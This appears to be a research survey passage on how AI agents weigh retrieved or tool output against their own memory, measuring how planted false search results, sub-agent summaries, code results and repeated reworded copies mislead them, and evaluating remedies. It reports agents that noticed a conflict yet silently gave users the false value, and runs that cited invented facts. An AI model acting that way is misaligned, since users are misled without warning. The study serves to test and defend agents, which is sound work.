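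Longpre and colleagues kept the questions that a model answered correctly with the original passage, but the model may not have been able to answer them without it. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2023) instead had the model write about a subject from memory, then altered that text to create the conflict. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) points out that a planted answer may not conflict with memory if the model can't produce the right answer on its own. The model might even give the planted answer from memory.

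Later results were mixed. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) describes an experiment in which models tended to give the answer they had memorized when they saw evidence both for and against it. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) gave six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and place names, each with a single document. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When only the document was right, the six models gave its answer 79% to 90% of the time.

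Wu and colleagues also varied the size of the error. For example, a document might replace Miami with Fort Lauderdale, an invented city called Marisole or the absurd "Miameme". Models adopted the wrong answer less often when it was further from the truth and when they had been more confident in their own answer.

### Planting errors in three tools

In those tests, the researchers put the document straight into the prompt. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to agents that make their own tool calls, testing 14 models with three tools.

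- **Web search.** Agents answered 418 questions from FreshQA and could search as often as they liked. Another language model rewrote the search results so that the planted answer fitted the surrounding text.
- **Sub-agent.** A sub-agent is a second language model that does part of the job and reports back. Agents had to summarise research papers and novels using the sub-agent's five-sentence summaries, some of which contained a false claim.
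- **Code.** Agents solved 300 arithmetic problems with a Python tool. The researchers multiplied every number in its output by a factor that stayed the same throughout the problem.

A question counted as baseline-correct if the model answered it correctly in at least two of three closed-book attempts. The search tests used three kinds of planted wrong answer: plausible, invented and unrelated. For a question asking who the German chancellor is, the plausible answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor, the invented one was "Teslan Fengrave", and the unrelated one was "11", the answer to another question. The table gives averages across the 14 models.

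| Tool | Planted content | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Plausible answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Search | Invented answer | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Search | Unrelated answer | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent | A main claim replaced by a false one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | A false claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code | Result wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code | Result wrong by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

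For search, the gap between 68.0% and 56.4% implies that models adopted the plausible answer on roughly 80% of the questions they couldn't answer themselves. For code, the two rates are nearly equal because the models could solve about 85% of the problems unaided. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of them without the tool, but adopted the wrong result on 60.2% of the problems it could solve.

Agents seem to check whether a search result has the right form more reliably than whether it is true. A number can't be a chancellor, so "11" is easy to reject, while an invented name looks like a possible answer. Something similar happened with code, where half of the planted errors also reversed the sign of the result. With small errors, the override rate was 15.5% when the sign was reversed and 50.9% when it wasn't. The average of 33.5% therefore understates how often agents accept an error that leaves the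 sign unchanged. Agents also resisted errors better in calculations that are easy to check, with override rates of 13.0% for addition and 57.7% for logarithms.

In search, the override rate for plausible answers was nearly as high on facts that never change (53.9%) as on facts that change quickly (56.1%). Agents may override some correct answers because they assume their memory is out of date, but this is unlikely to explain all the overrides. For example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they had no tools. After reading altered search results, several named Albert II, a monkey that reached space in 1949 but never went into orbit.

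With plausible answers planted in the search results, override rates ranged from 21.3% for Gemini-3.7-flash to 76.4% for GPT-5.4-nano. Reasoning before answering lowered the rate for Qwen3-30B from 75.2% to 38.5%. Larger models generally adopted fewer planted answers, though not with every tool. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) reports the opposite for agents with a graph neural network, a specialised model that classifies items by the links between them. Those agents copied the network's output wholesale, and stronger models did so more completely. Developers therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be better at evaluating its tools' output.

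### Four frontier models

Yang and colleagues also ran a smaller search test on four leading models, with 90 questions and plausible wrong answers. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Right without tools | Planted answer reached the agent | Adoption rate | Override rate | Planted answer given, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 83.3% | 52.0% | 36.5% | 43% |
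| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9% | 60.0% | 59.3% | 33.3% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6% | 72.2% | 49.2% | 40.0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.0% | 100% | 48.9% | 34.9% | 49% |

These models did better than the 14-model average of 56.4%, but they gave up at least a third of the right answers that the planted evidence contradicted. The test is too small to rank them. The 95% interval for Sonnet's override rate is 14% to 55%, and the rates are based on a single closed-book attempt per question.

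The adoption rate excludes questions where the agent never saw the planted answer. Sonnet had the highest adoption rate, but it gave the planted answer on a smaller share of all questions than Grok, probably because it answered many questions without searching. The last column measures how much damage a bad search engine would do, and the two rates before it measure how an agent treats what it reads.

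Overrides were also common in longer tasks. On questions that required several searches, three models had an average override rate of 47.3%. In another test, six models had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. When both the fact and the calculation came back wrong, average accuracy fell from over 98% to between 20% and 26%.

### Agents that notice the conflict

An agent that adopts a doubtful value can still warn the user, but in the search and code tests, only 4.2% of final answers containing the planted value included a warning. Two thirds of those warnings came from the search runs of one model, Muse-Glimmer-30B. Without that model, the share of these answers with a warning was 1.5%.

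The agents often seem to have noticed that something was wrong. Nearly all the models called the code tool more often when its results were false. Yang and colleagues also read the reasoning of two Qwen models in the code runs where the models had adopted a wrong result. The two models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of these runs, and stated the correct value in 73% and 64%, before giving the user the wrong one. They mentioned a conflict less often in the search runs, at 50% and 59%.

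These figures probably overstate how often the models identified the error, because the label also covers doubts about rounding and formatting. Two GPT-5.4 models mentioned a conflict in only 4% to 15% of cases, but OpenAI releases only summaries of its models' reasoning, which may leave out such doubts.

The code test also made checking harder because the factor stayed the same. An agent that reran its program got the same wrong number and may have taken this as confirmation. A sum with a known answer would have revealed the fault. With a factor of 1.5, for instance, the tool would have returned 6 for 2 + 2.

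Yang and colleagues then presented the same kind of false content to six models in different ways. The table gives adoption rates.

| | As a tool return | In the user's message | Under a "Context" heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Sub-agent summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Code results | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

The models nearly always corrected a wrong calculation that came from the user, but they often accepted one from the Python tool. Part of the difference may come from the system prompts, since the one for the code tool included the instruction "Use the tool to solve the problem", while the one for search only mentioned that a tool was available. An agent also has good reason to expect Python to multiply correctly. An evaluator who pastes a wrong calculation into the prompt would therefore greatly underestimate how often an agent accepts the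 same error from its own tool.

### Instructions, position and search training

For search results, the way they reached the model made much less difference, so tests that supply fixed passages are still informative. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, ran such a test on fifteen systems. For each question they changed one assertion in a passage so that it supported a wrong answer of the same type. Their misleading rate is

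MR = baseline-correct questions answered with the planted value and not the right one / all baseline-correct questions.

This measure is the same as the override rate, except that every system receives the altered passage whether or not it would have searched, and a question counts as baseline-correct if the system answers it correctly in a single closed-book attempt.

Zhou and colleagues ran every question under each of two instructions. The "strict" instruction was to treat the documents as the primary source of truth "even if the documents appear mistaken". The "soft" instruction was to "prefer your own knowledge if the documents conflict with well-known facts". In one case, the right answer was *Tomb Raider* and the altered passage supported *Uncharted*. The model answered *Tomb Raider* under the soft instruction and *Uncharted* under the strict one.

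The table gives misleading rates for three sets of factual questions, averaged from the published group figures.

| Systems | TriviaQA, soft | TriviaQA, strict | HotpotQA, soft | HotpotQA, strict | SearchQA, soft | SearchQA, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven commercial or large models | 9.8% | 21.9% | 12.2% | 25.5% | 8.5% | 18.8% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights | 24.5% | 37.0% | 25.3% | 42.7% | 22.6% | 35.4% |
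| Four agents trained to search | 37.6% | 48.0% | 40.0% | 49.9% | 35.5% | 45.5% |

Across all fifteen systems, the strict instruction to rank documents above memory raised the misleading rate by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the question set. This increase is expected, because a system that follows a mistaken document under that instruction is doing as it was told. The rates under the soft instruction are better evidence of over-reliance, because that instruction allowed the systems to disregard the document.

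Zhou and colleagues tested whether the strict instruction helps models correct their own mistakes, using 500 TriviaQA questions with Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. The strict instruction raised the override rate by 14.0 points for Llama and 9.7 points for Qwen. On questions the models had got wrong closed-book, accurate passages led them to the right answer 70% to 73% of the time under either instruction, so the strict one showed no clear benefit to offset the extra errors.

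The position of the planted answer within the passage also mattered. Under the strict instruction, the average misleading rate on TriviaQA was 37.0% when the answer came near the end, 31.4% near the beginning and 30.3% in the middle. The order was the same on the other two sets. A closer check used two models and 300 questions. Under the strict instruction, a planted answer near the end misled the models 10.9 and 9.6 points more often than one in the middle, but the difference between the beginning and the middle could be chance. Evaluators comparing models should therefore put the planted answer in the same place for all of them.

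Agents trained to search gave the planted answer most often on every question set. Search-R1 gave it for about 41% of the TriviaQA questions it had answered correctly at baseline under the soft instruction, and 50% under the strict one. The training reward may be one reason. If the passages in training are mostly accurate, copying from them usually earns the reward, so the agent has few chances to learn when to distrust them.

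The comparison doesn't prove that the training is responsible, because the four agents also differ from the other models in other ways, and each system's rate is based on a different set of questions. Zhou and colleagues also switched off live search, so the agents couldn't look for a second source, as their training had prepared them to do.

### How far to trust the rates

The altered passages seem to cause the errors. In the 500-question test, the two models gave the planted answer in at most 0.3% of cases when the passage was unaltered, and in 50% to 65% when it was altered. Human annotators checked 1,000 of the edits for fluency, support for the planted answer and similar qualities, and 88.1% passed every check. It is less clear how well the error rates predict what would happen in ordinary use.

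A real search usually returns several pages, and some of them may contradict a false one. Yang and colleagues prevented this by altering every result that gave the right answer and discarding any that still contained it after editing. They did the same for follow-up searches. The setup is realistic for a search service that writes a single summary, but not for one that returns a list of independent pages with one error among them.

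Some evidence suggests that other documents make a wrong source less likely to mislead a model. When Wu and colleagues added four more documents to each question, GPT-4o and Claude Opus adopted the false value less often, though their overall accuracy also fell. Differences within *RAG-Stress* are consistent with this. Under the strict instruction, Llama-3-8B had a misleading rate of about 38% in the main TriviaQA test and 64.5% in the 500-question test. In the smaller test, Zhou and colleagues made sure that none of the other passages contained the right answer, which may explain part of the gap, but they also used a compressed version of the model and a different selection of questions.

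Other documents don't always protect an agent, however, since the single page that Lin and colleagues planted nearly always misled their agents when the agents searched. The best way to test a particular agent is to alter one of five search results, then two, and so on up to all five, and report the override rate at each step. This requires five times as many runs, but it shows how much contrary evidence it takes to displace a right answer.

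Comparisons between models are also imperfect because each model has its own set of baseline-correct questions. Of 1,000 English medical questions, GPT-5.6 answered 912 correctly at baseline and Mistral-7B answered 541. GPT-5.6's set probably includes many harder questions, and models change an answer more easily when their confidence in it is lower. Under the strict instruction, the misleading rates were 21.4% for GPT-5.6 and 44.2% for Mistral-7B, which may therefore understate GPT-5.6's advantage.

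Scoring both models only on questions that both answer correctly without a source removes this problem. Zhou and colleagues did this for Llama and Qwen, which left 232 of the 500 test questions. The strict instruction still raised the override rate, by 17.7 and 9.9 points. With many models, the shared set may shrink to the easiest questions, so the rate on each model's own set is also worth reporting.

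Lucky closed-book guesses also raise the override rate, because a model gives up a guess more readily than an answer it knows. The problem is worst with multiple-choice questions. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, seven models used a sub-agent's report to answer four-option questions about long documents. They scored 40.3% without the report, and their override rate was 91.9%.

Suppose a model knows 20% of the answers to such questions and guesses the rest at random, scoring 40% on average. If one correct attempt counts as knowing the answer, half of its baseline-correct questions will be guesses, and if the rule is two out of three, 38% will be. Much of the 91.9% may therefore come from models abandoning guesses, which is sensible when the sub-agent has read the document and the agent hasn't. Requiring four or five correct attempts out of five would remove most of the guesses, but it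 would take more runs and leave fewer questions.

Finally, neither rate counts cases where an agent loses a right answer without giving the planted value instead. Suppose the first agent in the worked example gives the planted value on 60 of its 120 known questions, keeps the right answer on 40, withholds an answer on 12 and makes some other mistake on 8. Its override rate is 50%, but it has lost two thirds of its right answers. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, when Llama-3 was right and the document was wrong, it gave neither answer 26.3% of the time. If evaluators publish all four counts, readers can tell an agent that adopts false values from one that withholds more answers when sources disagree with it.

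## Deciding when to believe a source over memory

The override rate measures how often an agent abandons a correct answer because of a false source, but only the evaluator knows which answers were correct. When a source contradicts its memory, the agent has to decide which to believe based on how confident it is in its own answer and how reliable the source seems. An agent that never changed its answer would have an override rate of zero, but it would also reject every correction. Evaluators should therefore judge any method of reducing overrides by both the errors it prevents and the corrections it blocks.

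### Weighing memory against a source

Bayes' rule combines the two considerations. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose an agent gives answer A a probability of 0.80 from memory and answer B a probability of 0.10, with the rest spread over other answers. It then finds a source that gives B. The source would give B with probability 0.90 if B were true and 0.05 if A were true. The new odds are

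odds of B to A = (0.10 / 0.80) × (0.90 / 0.05) = 0.125 × 18 = 2.25.

The agent started at eight to one in favour of A and should now prefer B. If its memory had given A 0.97 and B 0.01, the odds of B against A would now be (0.01/0.97) × 18, or about 0.19 to 1, so the agent should keep A. This source can overturn a remembered answer only if the agent's prior odds in favour of that answer were less than 18 to 1.

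B can be the likelier answer and still not be safe to state. If the source would also give B 5% of the time when some other answer is true, the full probabilities are as follows.

| Memory before the search | A afterwards | B afterwards | Best response if the confidence threshold is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.80, B 0.10 | 30% | 67% | Search again, or withhold an answer |
| A 0.97, B 0.01 | 83% | 15% | Answer A |

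The 5% in this example is the chance of one particular wrong answer, not the source's overall error rate. A source with many errors may rarely make this one, but an outdated page will name the previous office holder nearly every time. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the most dangerous tool error is a wrong answer the model already finds plausible, and that tests with arbitrary wrong values can miss it. In tool tests by Yang and colleagues, plausible false answers likewise displaced far more correct answers than unrelated answers did.

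The calculation also needs a reliable estimate of how often the model's memory is right. In *ClashEval*, Wu and colleagues measured the probability that GPT-4o assigned to the words of its closed-book answers. It averaged 67.5%, but only 46.7% of the answers were right. The model was overconfident on recent news, where the probability averaged 46.9% and accuracy was 8.8%, and underconfident on Olympic records, where the probability averaged 49.8% and accuracy was 62.8%. An evaluator can check a sample of answers at each level of confidence and use the measured accuracy in place of the model's probability.

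### Why five copies are not five witnesses

Suppose the agent finds five pages that all give B. If their errors were independent, the pages would multiply the odds of B by 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, and overturn even the confident memory. If four of the pages copied the fifth, they would add nothing and the factor would still be 18. An agent usually can't tell which is the case. If *c* is the chance that all five share one origin, the factor is

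[c × 0.9 + (1 − c) × 0.9⁵] / [c × 0.05 + (1 − c) × 0.05⁵].

| Chance of a shared origin | Factor for five pages | Odds of B to A, with memory at 0.97 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.9 million | 19,500 |
| 10% | 124 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 30 | 0.31 |
| 100% | 18 | 0.19 |

Even a 10% chance that one source copied another removes nearly all the extra weight their agreement would add. That weight should depend on the number of separate origins, which *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes from the number of records a search returns. The number of origins can differ from claim to claim, because two articles may rely on the same measurement for one claim and have independent evidence for another.

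*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) tested how search agents respond to repeated false claims. The study added up to eight reworded copies of a false claim to a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages and kept the passage containing the right answer. The agents could search up to four times and saw three passages per search. The main comparison covered three sizes of Qwen2.5 and Search-R1, using questions that each agent had answered correctly with the unaltered collection. The agents switched to the false answer on 29–48% of these questions when one copy was added, and on 58–66% when eight were added. These rates don't measure how often a source overrides memory, since the agents may have found their original answers by searching.

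The copies misled agents largely by crowding the right passage out of the search results. For the one untrained and two trained agents examined more closely, the share of runs that retrieved this passage fell from 53–72% with one copy to 20–31% with eight. With eight copies, agents gave the false answer in 70–85% of runs that missed the passage but only 25–34% of runs that retrieved it. When agents retrieved the passage, the rate of false answers was about the same with one copy as with eight. The agents also stopped searching sooner. Search-R1 averaged 2.5 searches per question in the unaltered collection and 1.9 with eight copies, whether the copied claim was true or false.

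Yang, Zeng and Li conclude that agents weigh the evidence well once they have it. This is probably too generous, because the runs that reached the right passage may have involved easier questions, and an agent that searched twice saw at most six passages, so it can't have read all eight copies. Stopping early is still the better-supported explanation for most of the damage.

A developer's test called EchoNet had similar results. According to Daily News' *EchoNet Benchmark Tests 9 Open LLMs on Spotting Misinformation in Agentic Search*, nine open models easily spotted isolated false pages, but their average accuracy fell by 22 points when several fake pages surrounded a real one. GLM 5.2 and the Qwen3.8 models were never fooled. The article doesn't give the number of questions or fake pages, so EchoNet adds little evidence to the larger experiment.

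Most models already discount exact repetitions, according to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, but reworded copies are harder to detect and remove before the model reads them. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), a detector that compared wording recognised none of the articles that a language model had rewritten. Checking whether a report added new names and quotations worked better. This cut the share of reworded lies that an LLM judge accepted from 67% to between 14% and 41%, depending on the test, but it recognised only 17% of ordinary articles derived from the same source.

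Discounting copies can also make a model reject true claims. When the copies were removed, one judge, Llama 3.2, accepted true claims 10 percentage points less often, because repetition had made it more likely to accept any claim, true or false. Telling a model where its documents come from can also make it underrate independent ones. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites a reduction of 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, which lowers the odds by only 4% to 11%.

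Yang, Zeng and Li instead trained agents to keep searching past the copies of the false claim. The table compares this training with two filters on Qwen2.5-7B, with eight copies in the collection.

| Method | Switched to the false answer | Right answers | Abstained when the right passage was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 58.8% | 5.5% | 49.2% |
| TrustRAG, which groups similar passages and filters them | 22.8% | 9.4% | 48.0% |
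| MADAM-RAG, in which models debate the documents | 48.4% | 2.8% | 84.4% |
| EchoSpec training | 28.9% | 16.7% | 37.6% |

TrustRAG prevented the most false answers, but a filter can't restore a passage that the agent never retrieved. EchoSpec tripled the number of correct answers, though the agent still failed on five out of six questions and became less likely to abstain when it should. MADAM-RAG abstained on 76% of questions even when the collection was unaltered, so it would lose most correct answers in ordinary use.

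### Fidelity or truth

All this assumes that the user wants the truth about the world. Someone who asks for a summary of a document wants to know what it says, even where it is wrong. If an article claims that *Wonderwall Music* reached number 12 in the British chart, which it never entered, a summary should not silently correct the claim.

| Request | Standard | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| "Summarise this article" | Fidelity | Attribute the chart position to the article, and add separately that it appears to be wrong |
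| "According to this article, how high did the album get?" | Fidelity | Number 12, with the same note |
| "How high did the album get in Britain?" | Truth | It didn't chart, though one article gives number 12 |
| "Is this article accurate?" | Both | Compare the article's claim with other sources |

Sometimes an answer can only be judged by whether it matches the source. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had to report the colours assigned to meaningless codes, sometimes from false records. The paper acknowledges that repeating a false record could be competent work, because the model had no other evidence about the codes.

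An instruction can set how strongly a model should favor a source over its memory. Wu and colleagues compared three such instructions with GPT-4. The strict one read "You MUST absolutely strictly adhere to the following piece of context" and told the model not to use its own knowledge. The loose one asked for "reasonable judgment based on what you know" about the subject. Under the loose instruction, GPT-4 followed the document less often, and this rate fell more steeply as its confidence in its own answer rose. The strict instruction in *RAG-Stress* likewise made models repeat more planted errors.

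Many systems use prompts that don't tell the model whether to repeat a document that conflicts with its memory. One example is the standard instruction in *ClashEval*, "Use the following pieces of retrieved context to answer the question", which came from templates in two popular software libraries. A developer can avoid the ambiguity by specifying which source to answer from and what to do if it seems wrong, for example: "Answer from the handbook. If it seems out of date, give its answer and point out the problem."

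For open questions, the agent should mention a conflict whenever the answer it rejects is still likely enough to matter. In the earlier illustration, B ends up at 67% and A at 30%, so the agent should give both answers and explain the doubt. With A at 83% and B at 15%, it can answer A and add that one source disagrees. It should not mention an absurd value, such as "11" for the name of a chancellor. Even when it mentions a conflict, the agent should still favor the more likely answer.

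### Choosing between two answers by probability

*ClashEval* (2024) tested models that are now long out of date, but it measured both sides of the trade-off. Across its six subjects, when the probability of the remembered answer rose by 10 percentage points, the chance of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, so confidence often had only a slight effect.

Models were also less likely to accept large errors, but they still accepted some wrong values. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It kept its answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but changed it when the document gave either the correct 30 mg or an incorrect 45 mg.

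Wu and colleagues turned these findings into a correction that needs no training.

1. The model answers once without the document and once with it.
2. The program averages the probabilities the model gave to the word fragments of each answer.
3. It keeps the answer with the higher average.

The comparison was uneven because answers given with a document nearly always had high probabilities. The calibrated version therefore compares each answer's rank among answers of the same type. If the answer from memory has a higher probability than 90% of the model's other answers from memory, and the answer with the document has a higher probability than 70% of the other answers given with a document, the method selects the answer from memory.

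The table shows the effect of the calibrated version on conflicts where only one of the two answers was right. The paper reports each error as a share of the combined total for both kinds of conflict, so the rates here are twice the published ones.

| Model | Followed a false document, before and after | Kept a wrong memory against a right document, before and after | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
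| GPT-4o | 61% → 21% | 4% → 17% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% → 22% | 6% → 29% | 37% |
| Llama-3 | 53% → 22% | 4% → 38% | 52% |

If a remedy prevents *a* errors per 100 conflicts with a false source and loses *b* correct updates per 100 conflicts with a right one, it helps on balance when the share of false sources exceeds

b / (a + b).

For GPT-4o this is 13/(13 + 39), or about 25%. The correction looks good in *ClashEval* because false documents account for half of the conflicts in the score. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%.

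Most services retrieve far fewer false documents. Suppose 95% of documents are right and GPT-4o knows 46.7% of the answers, as in the study. Of 1,000 questions, about 23 would then pair a right memory with a false document, and about 506 would pair a wrong memory with a right document. The correction would prevent about 9 errors but block about 65 correct updates. It fails here because it leaves out the source's reliability, which is part of Bayes' rule. A developer could keep the method but require a much larger gap in confidence before memory overrules a source with a good record.

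### Prompts, labels and retraining for agents

Yang and colleagues tried several remedies on agents that call their own tools. They first tested three additions to the prompt on six models. In "compare", they told the agent to check each tool result against what it knew and what the task required; in "verify", to resolve conflicts by calling tools again; and in "disclose", to report conflicts and explain its final answer. In the table, accuracy is measured on runs with a working tool, and adoption on runs with planted errors.

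| Added instruction | Search, accuracy | Search, adoption | Sub-agent, accuracy | Sub-agent, adoption | Code, adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 75.4% | 68.1% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 90.9% | 67.6% | 63.7% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 94.2% | 70.0% | 69.9% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 93.3% | 72.0% | 66.4% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Accuracy with a working code tool stayed at 99.8% or above throughout. For search, comparing led the agent to adopt 7.8 fewer false answers per 100 false returns, but it also lost 3.3 right answers per 100 correct returns, so it improves accuracy overall only if more than about 30% of returns are false. Even that threshold is optimistic, since an agent that rejects the planted answer may give another wrong one. Verifying led the agent to adopt 5.4 fewer false answers with no measured loss of accuracy, so it is the better default, although it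 requires extra calls.

Verification may also work better outside the experiment, because the altered follow-up searches left the agents no accurate second source to find. On the open web, an agent might find an accurate source or another copy of the same error.

Labels on the search results had little effect on how often agents adopted them. The researchers marked the altered results with a source, such as Reuters or Reddit, or with a reliability rating, and told the agents to consider it. On average, agents adopted 70.3% of altered results labeled "Low" and 74.9% of those labeled "High". With numerical ratings, adoption was 71.5% at a reliability of 0.10 and 73.7% at 0.95. A source that is right one time in ten should carry very little weight, but the agents adopted its results almost as often as those of a source rated 0.95.

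Without any label the average was 75.4%, but much of the apparent improvement comes from GPT-OSS-20B, whose rate fell from 81.4% to between 67% and 75% under every label, including "High". In the fine-tuning experiment the same model adopted 68.8% of planted answers with no label, so the drop may come from some other change in the setup. The difference between "Low" and "High" is therefore the safer measure of the labels' effect. Yang and colleagues labelled only false results, so the test doesn't measure how many correct updates models would reject if a label of "Low" were mistaken.

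They also retrained three open models. "Recovery" training used examples of successful runs, including some in which the model had resisted a false search result. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) used pairs of responses to the same false result and favoured the one that resisted it. GRPO rewarded right answers whether the search results were correct or false. Each cell gives accuracy with correct search results, then how often the model adopted false ones.

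| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% / 83.1% | 94.5% / 68.8% | 95.5% / 67.2% |
| Recovery examples | 90.7% / 78.6% | 85.6% / 78.6% | 91.9% / 71.6% |
| DPO | 91.1% / 78.4% | 93.8% / 67.4% | 95.2% / 66.1% |
| GRPO | 92.1% / 80.6% | 94.7% / 71.3% | 95.5% / 68.1% |

Training on recovery examples made two of the three models worse on both measures. DPO lowered adoption in all three, but only by 1.1 to 4.7 points. It breaks even when between 21% and 33% of returns are false. Neither method did better than the instruction to verify, which needs no training, though larger training sets might change that.

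The last remedy was steering, which changes a model's internal state while it writes. With the code tool, linear probes could distinguish correct returns from false ones almost perfectly, even when the model accepted both. Yang and colleagues averaged the internal states after each kind of return and added a multiple of the difference to the model's state as it generated its answer. At a mild setting, Qwen3-30B adopted fewer false results and solved more problems, and it lost no accuracy when the tool worked. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B also adopted fewer false results but gained little accuracy, so they must often have replaced one wrong answer with another. At the strongest setting, all three models lost accuracy even when the tool's results were correct.

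Steering requires access to the model's internal state and separate tuning for each model. The researchers tested it on only 100 arithmetic problems, which the model can solve without a source. When a search result contains a false name, the model's internal state may not show a similar sign of the error.

### Training for each of the four cases

*ERA* (Shin et al., April 2026) trains a model on the four cases from Divide-Then-Align, in which the model either knows the answer or doesn't, and the passages are either good or bad. For each case, the training data pairs a preferred response with responses to avoid, and DPO makes the preferred one more likely.

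| Case | Preferred response | Responses to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Known, good passages | The right answer | "I don't know" |
| Known, bad passages | The right answer | Errors taken from the passages, and "I don't know" |
| Unknown, good passages | The right answer | Errors made with or without the passages, and "I don't know" |
| Unknown, bad passages | "I don't know" | Errors from memory or the passages, and the right answer |

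*ERA* also gives more weight to training examples with a conflict. Two added components predict which case a question belongs to, one from the question alone and one from the question with its passages. Each divides a total belief of 1 between "supported", "unsupported" and "undecided". The conflict score is

κ = supported₁ × unsupported₂ + unsupported₁ × supported₂,

where 1 is the component without the passages and 2 the one with them. The example's weight is then

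w = 1 + γ × κ × (1 − undecided₂),

where γ sets how strongly conflicts count. Suppose the component without passages puts 0.7 on supported and 0.1 on unsupported, and the one with passages puts 0.1 and 0.8. Then κ is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.57, and with γ = 1 the weight is 1 + 0.57 × 0.9, or about 1.5. If the second component is mostly undecided, the weight stays close to 1, so the model learns less from conflicts with unclear passages.

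For both components, "supported" covers the two cases in which the passages contain the answer. The component without passages therefore predicts whether retrieval will succeed. κ can be high even when the model remembers the same answer that the passages give, so it does not directly measure conflict between memory and source.

Shin and colleagues compared *ERA* with Divide-Then-Align, the earlier method, using three sets of factual questions and three passages per question.

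| Measure | Qwen3-8B, earlier method | Qwen3-8B, *ERA* | Llama-3.1-8B, earlier method | Llama-3.1-8B, *ERA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right when only memory has the answer | 38.0% | 60.6% | 51.0% | 50.4% |
| Right when only the passages have it | 31.9% | 45.4% | 32.2% | 36.7% |
| Abstains when neither has it | 47.6% | 40.8% | 59.6% | 75.9% |
| Overall F1 | 46.5% | 54.5% | 52.4% | 60.4% |

The overall score, which balances answering and abstaining, rose by 8 points for both models, but for different reasons. Qwen got much better at resisting bad passages but abstained less often when it should have. Llama got better at abstaining but no better at resisting bad passages. On a separate set of questions about news events, *ERA* roughly doubled the answer F1 of the earlier method, which refused too many questions it could have answered.

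Both models are still weak at updating correctly, and gave the right answer less than half the time when only the passages contained it. For Llama, a much simpler rule did slightly better in both conflict cases by withholding any answer whose tokens had an average log-probability below a fixed threshold. It answered correctly on 56.8% of questions where only memory had the answer and 39.2% where only the passages did. But it abstained on just 31.4% of the questions that neither could answer, compared with 75.9% for *ERA*. The extra training is therefore worthwhile mainly where an invented answer does more harm than a missing one.

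## Finding the step at which a run went wrong

A developer has to know what caused a wrong answer before choosing a remedy. The agent may have found no useful page, trusted a bad source, or read the right page and miscalculated. A better search engine may help with the first problem and training to resist bad sources with the second, but neither will fix a miscalculation. The developer can look for the cause in the run's log, which records the agent's queries, tool returns, written reasoning and final answer. In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave eight agents tasks whose decisive evidence was not visible at first. The agents reached relevant pages but rarely extracted that evidence, and 12.6% of the runs cited invented facts.

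### Six questions to ask about a run

An evaluator can work through these questions in order.

| Question | What to check | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Did the question have an answer? | The reference answer, its date and a reliable source | The agent answers a question with a false premise, or the answer key is out of date |
| Did the agent search? | The queries in the log, and several closed-book attempts | The agent guesses at something it doesn't know |
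| Did the results contain the answer? | The full text of every tool return and opened page | Poor queries, a weak search engine or a false page |
| Did the agent use the answer? | Whether the fact turns up in later reasoning, queries or the final answer | The agent opens the right page and overlooks the fact |
| Did it combine the facts correctly? | The same calculation or inference, redone by hand | The agent has every fact and draws the wrong conclusion |
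| Should it have abstained? | The evidence it had when it answered, and the closed-book attempts | The agent guesses without support, or withholds an answer it had good reason to give |

It is usually best to fix the earliest fault first. But the question about abstaining applies to every run, because an agent that finds nothing and then invents an answer has made a second mistake.

Some faults are easy to see in a log. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, an agent reasoned that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without searching. In another run, the agent read a file of shops' revenues and rents correctly but returned nothing because it never calculated the ratio the question asked for. It is harder to tell whether an agent used a fact, since it may rely on one without mentioning it. The LiveBrowseComp study traced where the key words of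 each query first appeared, which helps to show whether the agent was following its evidence or checking a guess.

### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a definition that helps decide whether the search results contained the answer. The context is sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, meaning an answer of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace. The definition needs only the question and the retrieved text, so it can be applied to a live service, which has no reference answers. Searching the results for the words of a reference answer would also count pages that mention a name without answering the question.

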